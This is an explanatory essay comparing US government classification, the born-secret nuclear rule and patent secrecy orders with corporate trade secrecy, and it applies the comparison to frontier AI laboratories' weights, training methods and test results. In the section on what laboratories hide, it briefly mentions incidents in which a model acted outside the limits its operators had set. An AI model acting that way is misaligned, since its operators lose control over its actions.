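# State classification and corporate trade secrecy in dangerous technology programs

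## The two systems of secrecy

Governments and companies keep dangerous technology secret by different means. A government official classifies information by marking it as secret on national security grounds, and the people who receive it take on legal duties. A company relies on trade-secret law, contracts with its staff and partners, and its own decisions about what to publish. In the United States, classification has covered nuclear weapons work since the 1940s, while trade secrecy covers most industrial research. Trade secrecy is also the default for the frontier laboratories, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they are companies.

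### How the US government classifies

Most American classification is based on a presidential directive rather than a statute. President Obama issued the current order, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009, and its text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. The order still governed the system in August 2025, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). That office is part of the National Archives and inspects how agencies apply the order.

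An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

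Information is classified as Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. The order gives no scale for distinguishing serious from exceptionally grave damage, so the choice depends a good deal on the classifying official's judgment. An official who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified.

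Few people may make that judgment from scratch: the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials who hold a written delegation. The Information Security Oversight Office counted 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies in fiscal year 2024: 694 at Top Secret, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. Everyone else applies decisions already made. They carry over the markings from the classified material they copy or summarise, or take them from a classification guide, which lists what is secret in a given program and at what level. They sometimes make mistakes. The office's inspectors read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of them, most often a missing list of sources. These were largely paperwork errors, and they do not show that a third of the documents should have been public.

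To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it may trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Need to know is the rule that even cleared people see only what their work requires, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines is not entitled to see warhead designs. When information faces an exceptional threat and the normal rules seem too weak to protect it, a few senior officials have the authority to create a special access program, which limits access to a small number of people and which the agency must review every year.

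Need to know matters because so many people hold clearances that a clearance requirement alone would do little to keep information secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* gives 4,249,053 cleared employees and contractors for fiscal year 2015, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013. About 1.36 million people held Top Secret clearances at the start of fiscal 2016. Those counts are a decade old, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the government's more recent data on vetting had reliability problems significant enough to hamper oversight (GAO 2025).

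The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own names for clearances because it grants access to Restricted Data. This legal category covers information on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Congress created the category by statute, and information in it is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists. The department's L authorization requires an investigation like the one other agencies run for a Secret clearance, and its Q authorization requires one like that for Top Secret. The levels match only loosely, since a person needs a Q even for Restricted Data marked Secret. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that employers may not require job applicants to already hold an authorization,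 though the advertisement must warn them that the job requires a federal investigation.

Private companies do much of the government's secret work, and they gain access to classified information through the National Industrial Security Program, established in 1993. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) describes the process. The agency that awards a classified contract includes security clauses in it and tells the contractor which information is classified. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, decides whether the company is eligible and grants it a facility clearance. The company then sets up a security program under a common operating manual, including measures against insider threats, and undergoes inspections. If inspectors find certain weaknesses, DCSA can invalidate or revoke the clearance, and the company may lose its classified work.

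The state's secrecy rules reach far into private industry, but inspection is rather thin. The agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities with 329 field staff, or about 38 facilities each. In fiscal year 2025 it carried out over 4,600 security reviews, covering a little more than a third of the facilities, although Defense Department guidance sets a general baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months. It also recorded 815 security violations that year.

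Joining the program does not give a company the power to classify information. A contractor's employee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

### How companies keep secrets

A trade secret needs no official and no stamp. Under the federal definition, in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 as Congress amended it in 2016, almost any business, scientific or technical information qualifies if it meets three requirements:

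1. Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. It has actual or potential economic value because they do not know it.
3. Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

An alloy recipe, source code, or a list of customers can qualify as a trade secret. So can knowledge of what does not work, because it would spare a rival the same failures.

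The "proper means" in the first requirement include buying a competitor's product and taking it apart, and arriving at the same idea independently. The law therefore protects the owner against theft and broken confidences, but not against honest discovery. The third requirement is flexible. Locked rooms, passwords, limits on which employees may open which files and reminders to departing staff all count towards reasonable measures, but no inspector approves them. A court usually applies the three requirements only after something has gone wrong and the owner has sued. Until then, a company has only its lawyers' opinion that its secret qualifies for legal protection.

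The most familiar of these measures is the non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, a contract in which a person promises not to reveal specified information. Employees, suppliers, investors and prospective buyers all sign them. An NDA helps to prove that the owner took reasonable care. It can also cover information that does not qualify as a trade secret, because the duty comes from the promise and not from the information's commercial value. The company drafts the terms, which may cover one meeting or nearly everything an employee learns at work. Cleared government workers also sign non-disclosure agreements, but they undergo background investigations and the information they handle is formally marked, while a company may have little more than the signed agreement.

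A company is also generally free not to publish its research, and publication ends a trade secret at once. The usual alternative is a patent, which gives an inventor exclusive rights for about twenty years in return for a public description of the invention. A company has good reason to keep an invention secret if it doubts it could catch infringers or expects its lead to last longer than a patent would.

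### Preventing harm and protecting an advantage

Classification is meant to prevent harm to the nation, while trade secrecy is meant to protect a competitive advantage. The executive order forbids officials to classify information in order to "restrain competition", which is roughly what companies use trade secrets to do. It also forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. Officials do not always obey these rules, but a cleared person who thinks they have broken them may challenge the marking. A company claiming a trade secret does not have to show that disclosure would harm anyone else.

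Many secrets clearly belong to one system or the other. A plan for guarding a plutonium store has no market value, and a cheaper way to make window glass is not dangerous. But when a technology is both dangerous and profitable, keeping it secret serves both security and commercial advantage. A company that declines to publish a method can sincerely cite public safety while also keeping its rivals a year behind, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more from the decision not to publish alone.

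### The physicists who censored themselves

Nuclear secrecy began outside both systems. German chemists discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then working in New York, saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He had no power to classify research and no business to protect, so he could only ask colleagues not to publish. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, and over the next weeks pressed Enrico Fermi and others in America to hold back their measurements of the neutrons that fission releases.

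Niels Bohr, whose institute in Copenhagen had trained much of the field, objected. He thought a bomb would take a larger industrial effort than any country was likely to attempt, and he held that secrecy had no place in physics, which had advanced through open exchange across borders. Joliot-Curie's group settled the immediate question by publishing in March and again in April. The Americans then released their own papers, since withholding them no longer kept anything secret.

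The campaign had more success in 1940, with Europe at war, though compliance was still voluntary. Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite could serve in a reactor, and the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to refer papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. A new federal defence research committee took over the uranium work that summer. The Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942, and Congress wrote control of atomic information into law in 1946.

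*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, including Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard. Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous at best, though she thought his efforts probably contributed to the censorship that followed and made physicists more aware of where their research could lead. The events of 1939 support her view that his success was limited. A pact of silence among competitors fails when one capable group stays out, and Szilard had nothing to offer Joliot-Curie or threaten him with. The graphite result is better evidence of his success, but by then the scientists concerned had a common enemy and the journals had agreed to act as gatekeepers.

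Szilard chose not to publish, as companies now do, but for the purpose that classification later served. A frontier laboratory that withholds research because it might be dangerous is in a similar position, except that it also has competitors and investors.

### What a frontier laboratory has to hide

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the training, which gives them the kind of value that the trade-secret definition requires. Because weights are stored as a computer file, a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Hatz found that researchers who adapt nuclear non-proliferation to AI propose measures that include securing weights and controlling advanced chips.

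Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard. They consist of unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model, including which attempts failed, and engineers can remember much of it and take it with them when they change jobs. The nearest nuclear parallel is the design knowledge at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, which Soviet spies infiltrated. Toby Ord, in a 2022 study that Hatz summarises, concluded that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak at a similar rate even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos. One wartime program is limited evidence for that conclusion, which also concerns only ideas, and a file of weights may be easier to protect.

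A laboratory may also withhold the results of its tests, including tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Rivals would learn something from these results, but regulators and the public might learn more. Full publication could also show malicious users what to try. Preventing harm and protecting a competitive advantage can therefore both be reasons for secrecy, while the public interest in knowing about a danger is a reason to disclose.

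Incidents here are thefts, security failures and cases in which a model acted outside the limits its operators had set. Some reports of them contain technical detail that competitors could use, but often the company's reputation or legal position is at stake instead. A bare account of what went wrong is a weak trade secret, though an NDA may still cover it. The executive order bars officials from classifying such an account merely to avoid embarrassment, but trade-secret law has no general rule of that kind, only a requirement that the information have economic value.

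Finally, a company can keep secrets about a model it has trained, and may use internally, but has not released to the public. It can conceal what the model can do or that the model exists. Anyone who judges the state of the technology by the products on sale will then be out of date without knowing it.

The nuclear model of classification would only partly fit AI. Critics whom Hatz reviews point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy and private actors do much of the research. The government classified warhead designs without taking anything off the market, but classifying the workings of a general-purpose model would interfere with products that companies sell.

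Whether either system suits such secrets depends on what it covers and whether it binds only people who promised secrecy or anyone who learns the secret. It also depends on what happens to people who disclose secrets, what protection they have if they were exposing a danger, how often secrets leak to newspapers or foreign spies, and when secrecy expires automatically. Secrecy also deprives insiders of outside criticism and leaves outsiders to decide how much to take on trust. Weapons programs and ordinary companies differ considerably on these points, and a frontier laboratory may resemble one in some respects and the other in others.

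## What becomes secret and who is bound

If an engineer at a defence contractor measures how close a small drone can fly to a new radar before the radar detects it, the figure would help an enemy, but it isn't classified until someone with the right authority classifies it. A company's paint formula can become a trade secret without any such decision, and a nuclear weapon design is secret under federal law even if a private citizen works it out at home. Classification mostly binds people who have accepted access to secrets, and trade-secret law binds people who promised silence or got the information dishonestly, but the nuclear rule binds everyone.

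### From one decision to many copies

The first decision that a piece of information needs protection is called original classification. In the radar example, an official with written authority might rule that the detection distance is Secret because an enemy who knew it could plan an attack around it. Under the order the White House published, the official must then mark the document with the level, his or her name and position, a date or event that ends the secrecy, and a short reason. The official must also show which portions are classified, so that the rest of the report can circulate freely.

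Most people who mark documents as classified never decide whether the information should be secret. An analyst who puts a classified detection distance into a briefing, or a technician who copies it into a maintenance manual, is doing derivative classification. They must identify themselves, and if they draw on several classified sources, the new document takes the longest period of secrecy among them. One classification decision can therefore spread to many documents whose writers never considered whether the fact was dangerous.

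An official can also classify a combination of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the usual standard. For instance, public delivery dates and warehouse addresses might show which base is about to receive the radar. Officials cannot classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. Leaked information stays classified, so if a newspaper prints the detection distance, the engineer still has a duty not to confirm it.

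The government could classify the radar figure because the engineer produced it under a government contract. If a private company had built a radar with its own money and measured the same distance, officials could not have classified the result under the order, because the government would not own, produce or control it. They would need another power to restrict it, such as export controls or a secrecy order on a patent application. The order also imposes no duties on a reporter who never held a clearance, although the espionage statutes can apply to people who never signed a secrecy agreement.

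### Information born secret

Nuclear information has no such limit. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three nuclear subjects, excluding only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* begins with "all information" instead, so it covers an idea in a notebook as well as a table of measurements.

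The definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of who produced or owns the data, so it reaches private citizens. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, that the government cannot make something Restricted Data. It can only recognise that something fits the definition and, if it chooses, declassify it. A physicist who designs a bomb at home breaks no law by doing so, but commits an offence by communicating the design to anyone who lacks authorization. Since the physicist probably has no clearance either, he or she could also lose the right to keep the notes.

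Congress first considered a narrower rule. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. But lawmakers found it hard to separate the two. They also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and early in 1946 they learned that Soviet agents had been collecting atomic information in the United States and Canada. The Act they passed that August covered nearly everything in both categories. Quist traces the born-secret idea to an assumption that a new discovery might matter so much that it needed control before any official had reviewed it.

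For three decades the government enforced the rule on outsiders mainly by asking for cooperation. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear program, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies doing private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, stopped when the commission asked them to. Because the magazine and the companies complied, no court had to decide whether Congress could make a citizen's own work secret.

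In 1998 the Department of Energy issued regulations under which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could determine that privately generated information was Restricted Data, and had to do so personally and in writing. The first such determination, in 2001, concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the doctrine, because information that is secret from birth should not need an official to declare it secret. Quist objects to similar wording elsewhere in the regulations, arguing that an official cannot "classify" what the Act has already made secret. The requirement still benefits private inventors, since it keeps junior staff from making the decision.

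### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. Over six months he visited weapons facilities and interviewed employees with the Department of Energy's permission, and he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. His editors hoped to show that the secrecy kept citizens out of the debate but hid little from other countries.

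The magazine sent the draft to the department in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. Officials answered that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. The magazine's lawyers accepted clearances to read the classified evidence. Morland and the editors declined because a clearance came with a nondisclosure agreement that would have restricted what they could publish. As a result, they could not see all the evidence against them.

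The main dispute was whether the article contained anything new. Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore for the defence that any competent physicist could derive its contents from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb. Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, swore for the government that the design concepts were not in the public literature. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge sided with Bethe. He accepted that some of the information was public, but found that Morland's skill in selecting and combining it had produced a more accurate and complete account than any in print.

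Warren did not think anyone could build a bomb from the article, since that takes a large industry and many capable scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some blind alleys, because a single correct idea can save a weapons program a good deal of time. As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s left neutron multiplication out of an equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year.

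The government still had to satisfy the Constitution. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed narrow exceptions, such as for the location of troops in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. The justices in the majority disagreed about when the government could block publication. Justice Potter Stewart did not find that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation.

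Warren gave three reasons for treating the bomb article differently from the Pentagon Papers. The Papers described events three to twenty years old, and the government had shown little danger in them beyond embarrassment. Most important to him, Congress had passed a statute that specifically forbids the disclosure of Restricted Data by anyone with reason to believe this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He granted the injunction in late March 1979. He knew of no earlier restraint of this kind against an American publication, and Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* counts the case among the few in which a court has stopped a newspaper from publishing.

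The injunction did not depend entirely on the statute, because Warren also held that the danger would have justified one without it. His case for immediate harm was fairly weak, since a country would need a lot of industry before it could use the article. He decided the case mainly by comparing the two possible errors. A wrong ruling against the magazine would restrict speech until a later court corrected it, whereas a wrong ruling against the government could contribute to a nuclear war. This reasoning is sensible when the danger is likely enough, but Warren never estimated how likely it was. Without a minimum probability, the same argument would justify suppressing any publication that a judge thought had a small chance of leading to catastrophe.

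The injunction lasted about six months, and the information kept coming out. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with details of thermonuclear weapons on the shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The government replied that somebody had declassified it by mistake, and Warren ruled in June that this had not put it in the public domain. Scientists at Argonne complained that the government had tacitly confirmed in its affidavits that Morland's design was right, which no reader could have known from public sources. Then Chuck Hansen, a California programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, explained his own deductions in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The department declared the letter classified and obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on September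 16.

The government then dropped the case as moot. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), without giving reasons. Morland's article appeared in November, and the Justice Department announced the following year that it would not prosecute anyone.

No higher court has ruled on whether Congress may make a private citizen's work secret from the moment it is created, and a trial judge's preliminary injunction does not bind other courts. Quist, writing more than twenty years later, knew of no other case in which the government had sued a private party who refused to comply. Neither side had much reason to want another test, because the government could lose a doctrine that works well enough as a threat. Warren observed that much of the press, for its part, feared that an appeal over the hydrogen bomb would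 do lasting damage to First Amendment freedoms.

### What a company can stop

A paint company's new fast-drying formula is a trade secret only if the company takes reasonable measures to protect it. What counts as reasonable depends on the formula's value and on how others might get at it, but courts do not require every possible precaution. In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers working for an undisclosed client had flown over an unfinished chemical plant in Texas, where a secret process was visible from the air. A federal appeals court held that this was an improper way to learn the secret and that duPont did not have to pay for a roof over the construction site. A company that sends its formula to suppliers without asking them to keep it confidential has a much weaker claim. By contrast, information stays classified even if someone carelessly leaves off some of the required markings.

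A company that takes reasonable measures to keep its paint formula secret still cannot legally stop a rival from analysing a can of the paint, which is reverse engineering, or from finding the formula independently. Congress wrote both exceptions into federal law in 2016, though courts had long accepted them. Patent law is part of the reason. A patent holder can stop even independent inventors, but must publish the invention and loses that right when the patent expires. If trade-secret law also stopped independent inventors, a company could have a permanent monopoly without telling the public anything. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court let states protect trade secrets alongside federal patents partly because trade-secret protection is much weaker.

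International law has the same limit, and American negotiators tried to remove it. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) describes how the United States tried and failed to have trade secrets recognised as property in the TRIPS Agreement, the intellectual property treaty that took effect in 1995. The treaty uses only the term "undisclosed information" and requires countries to provide remedies when somebody obtains it through dishonest commercial practices. It also protects combinations, so a recipe can qualify when its ingredients are well known but their "precise configuration and assembly" is not. Warren reasoned in a similar way about Morland's article, but Morland could not publish, whereas a person who assembles the same recipe from public sources has no legal obligation to the paint company.

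When a chemist signs an NDA covering a formula, it binds only the chemist. A journalist who overhears the formula on a train, reads it in an open court file or works it out with an expert's help is mostly free to print it. But a rival who takes the formula from the chemist, and knows or ought to know that the chemist is breaking a promise, is liable under trade-secret law despite having signed nothing.

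A journalist might also be liable, but American courts are reluctant to block publication to protect a commercial secret. In 1999 Ford asked a federal judge in Michigan to stop Robert Lane, who ran a website about the company, from posting internal documents that employees had leaked to him. The judge thought Lane had probably violated the state's trade-secrets act but refused to forbid further publication because that would be a prior restraint. The courts gave far more weight to national danger than to commercial loss. Lane kept publishing after posting leaked documents, but *The Progressive* spent half a year under an injunction over an article whose writer had never had authorized access to a classified document.

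### Secrets that others can rediscover

Neither system can do much about someone who independently discovers a secret, except where the born-secret rule applies. How often this happens depends on the kind of secret. In *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, Quist builds on a distinction that the physicist Louis Ridenour drew in 1945. A subjective secret comes from a decision, such as a government's choice of an invasion date. No experiment will reveal the date, so an adversary has to steal it or wait for a leak. The date can be passed on in a few words and anyone can understand it, but the government can change it at the last moment, and it stops being secret when the invasion begins.

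An objective secret is a fact that others can discover for themselves. Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that if he thought of a number and kept it to himself, nobody could discover it. But if he refused to reveal the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed for a bomb, other scientists could still work it out. Objective secrets usually take long reports to explain and trained people to understand. They never change, and they may stay secret for years if the research is difficult.

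A bomb design lies between the two. It is a method for exploiting facts of nature, several designs may do the same job, and engineers can always improve on them. Quist nevertheless treats it as an objective secret because others can reach a working design on their own. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that other nations could solve the same problems with enough money, labour and time, and that it was "merely a case of relative speed".

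Ridenour concluded that concealment suits military plans, but that a country better protects its scientific position through what he called security by achievement, which meant letting its researchers talk freely and stay ahead. He recommended both concealment and achievement for weapon designs. The Defense Department seems to have adopted or at least seriously considered this approach in 1971, when a new policy called for keeping information unclassified in fields where the United States led the world and needed to keep its lead. Officials expected openness to speed up the work.

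Quist also argues that trade-secret law protects only objective secrets. He relies on a 1939 summary of American law that excluded one-off matters such as the amount of a bid or the date of a new model's launch. His claim is now dated because the current federal definition includes business information generally and lists "plans". But it still describes the typical trade secret, a process that a company uses for years and that a competent rival might discover.

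Morland and Hansen are good evidence that a determined amateur can rediscover at least the central concepts of a bomb design. Neither had to build or test anything, so little can be inferred about the engineering from their success. A country that has the concepts still needs skilled industry and special materials. Quist notes that secrecy cannot protect these, but export controls might.

A method for training an AI model is much the same kind of secret. Suppose a company finds that presenting its training data in a certain order cuts the cost of training by a third. Trade-secret law lets other researchers use, sell or publish the same order, or one that works as well, if they find it through their own experiments. If Congress passed a born-secret rule for AI research, those researchers would have to keep their own discovery secret. Someone would also have to define which mathematics the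 rule covered, a kind of line that lawmakers in 1946 could not draw even for nuclear physics.

Weights do not fit Quist's scheme so neatly. Training usually starts from random numbers and adjusts them many times, so a rival who used the same method would ordinarily get different numbers, even if the two models were about equally capable. The exact file is like the number in Ridenour's head because in practice nobody gets it without copying it. Unlike an invasion date, however, the file is very large and useless without powerful computers, and its owner cannot spoil a theft by changing plans, since the stolen copy keeps working.

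The right to independent discovery therefore matters a great deal for training methods and hardly at all for weights. A rival with an exact copy of a company's unreleased weights would struggle to argue that it produced them independently. But it may have developed an equally capable model on its own, in which case the first company has no claim against it.

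## Government secrecy orders on private inventions

Outside the nuclear field, an American who invents something dangerous with private money usually has no duty to keep it secret. That can change when the inventor applies for a patent, because the application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can respond with a secrecy order, which forbids disclosure and holds up the patent. Congress first allowed such orders in the First World War and revived them in 1940. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), Congress made them permanent with the 1951 act because it believed that people also invent useful weapons in peacetime. Congress also faced a deadline, because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have released the patents that were still secret.

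### From application to order

If an engineer with no government contract designs a sensor that can detect stealth aircraft and applies for a patent, staff at the Patent and Trademark Office will screen the application against a list of sensitive subjects, as they do every new application. The current list is classified. The last readable version dates from 1971 and includes solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable rafts as well as chemical warfare agents, so applicants can hardly guess what will attract attention. Only a few dozen of the roughly 10,000 employees under the commissioner for patents do this screening, according to a court declaration by Robert Stoll, a former commissioner, reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

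If the sensor matches something on the list, the office refers the application to a defense agency, such as the Air Force. According to *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide by the law firm Sierra IP Law, everyone who reads the application there must sign a dated acknowledgment. If the head of the agency then decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the Patent Office must issue the secrecy order, even if its own examiners disagree.

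USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three forms the order can take. The most permissive lets the engineer use the technical data widely and file in certain foreign countries, but blocks disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export. Another requires the engineer to handle classified data in the application like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers the remaining cases, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department. Examiners keep working on the application until the point where they would otherwise grant the patent. Under the standard wording, the engineer needs permission to describe the sensor to anyone who did not already know about it, even a new employee.

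The engineer may petition for permission to disclose the invention, or for the office to change or lift the order. The office forwards the petition to the defense agency, so the agency that wanted secrecy also judges the objection to it. An applicant who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The office expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order, and 20 to change one or permit a disclosure. Nestor doubts that many succeed, because applicants may not know why the government chose their invention. But the low number of petitions could also mean that many people under secrecy orders are military contractors who don't mind them.

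An order lasts one year, and the office must renew it whenever the agency gives notice that the national interest still requires secrecy. There is no limit on the number of renewals. In wartime an order lasts until a year after hostilities end, and in a declared national emergency until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 stayed in force so long that yearly renewal did not begin in practice until 1979.

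Inventors cannot avoid secrecy orders by applying abroad, because anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file it first in another country, even if no secrecy order exists. An American application counts as a request for that licence, and people who want to file abroad without an American application must request the licence separately. The patent office expects 6,948 of these separate requests a year, which show its staff inventions they would otherwise not see.

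An inventor who discloses an invention that is under a secrecy order or applies for a patent on it abroad without permission can lose the patent and any claim to compensation. Someone who does so wilfully, knowing of the order, also risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

The Act offers compensation for losses that the order causes and for the government's own use of the invention. The inventor applies to the agency, which may settle the claim in full. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what its head considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Losses are hard to prove, because an inventor barred from showing the product to customers or investors has no sales figures or offers to present in court. James Constant, whose radar tracking system was under an order from 1969 to 1971, claimed that he had lost financing and licences because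 of it. Sierra IP Law recounts that a federal court accepted these as valid grounds for a claim in 1980, but that he recovered nothing after trial because his evidence was speculative. A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

### John Doe orders

Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government made or funded, and the inventors often knew from the start that the work was sensitive. The rest are "John Doe" orders, which the Federation of American Scientists (2013) defines as orders on private inventors who had no government or military support. The Federation thinks these orders may be especially open to challenge under the First Amendment. Like the injunction against *The Progressive*, a John Doe order is a prior restraint on a private citizen, but an official imposes it without first going to a judge.

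In 2013 the federation knew of no such challenge in court. A year later, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force and the Defense Department on constitutional grounds. The government had put two secrecy orders on their method of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of the plane. It lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before trial, so the courts never ruled on the constitutional question. Nestor points out that an inventor may lose standing to sue once the government lifts an order, and proposes that Congress preserve that standing. Otherwise the government can avoid an unfavourable precedent by lifting an order whenever it seems likely to lose the case.

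### How many orders there are

The newest official figures are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data for fiscal years ending in September.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
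| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, and most were requested by the Navy (168) and the Air Force (113). None was a John Doe order, so the increase came from inventions in which the government already had a stake. Even then, fewer than one in a thousand of the about 600,000 applications a year led to an order.

Figures for fiscal 2025 are available only from secondary sources. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent attorney, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders. In over 25 years, none of Hansen's clients has received an order. An anonymous web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), reports that the government imposed 102 orders and rescinded 30 in fiscal 2025. The article's printed date must be wrong, since it covers 2025, but its figures are consistent with the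 official total for fiscal 2024.

The government lifted 81 orders in the five years to 2024, while about 6,000 were in force, which suggests that most last for a long time. But the table does not show the orders' ages, which technologies they cover, how many applications the agencies considered and released, or whether officials look carefully at an old order before renewing it. It also cannot show how many inventors decided not to apply. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that nobody outside the government knows the current criteria, so nobody can say how far invention secrecy extends.

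### Eleven thousand secret patents

The best evidence on how secrecy orders affect innovation comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued about 11,200 of them, roughly one for every 25 applications. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross combined wartime archives with data on nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He identified 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project's patents because the government kept them secret for much longer.

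Gross counted the patents that cited an invention to measure the later work that built on it. He relied on differences in how long inventions had been secret rather than simply comparing secret patents with the rest, because officials had picked out the more important inventions, which other patents would have cited more often anyway. The government lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from early 1945 for only months. Gross compared the citations of secret patents with those of other patents in the same technical class and filing year, then checked whether secret patents filed early in the war did worse in this comparison than those filed late. He also checked 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left open. Among these, the early filings did not do worse, which suggests that the effect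 came from the orders rather than the review.

Long secrecy reduced follow-on invention only when a patent's owner had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Among these owners, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The gap was widest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and then faded. Gross found no effect among the office's contractors, who could ask permission to share inventions with military suppliers, and none in the two groups combined. He concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the ideas were not lost for good.

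Patents did not have to list earlier work until 1947, so the citation counts miss some early follow-on inventions. Gross therefore also traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents through the titles of later ones. The results were similar, though fewer than 100 of the words came from secret patents.

To measure commercial use, he used the product catalogues of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference. This is what one would expect if the orders kept products off the market, but the evidence comes from one company, and a catalogue cannot show whether a rival sold something just as good.

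The orders also made firms less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–1950 than a similar firm with almost none secret. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the figure was 67 points. The data cannot rule out that some of these smaller firms kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they did cut back on research, since a change in legal strategy alone should have shown up more in large firms.

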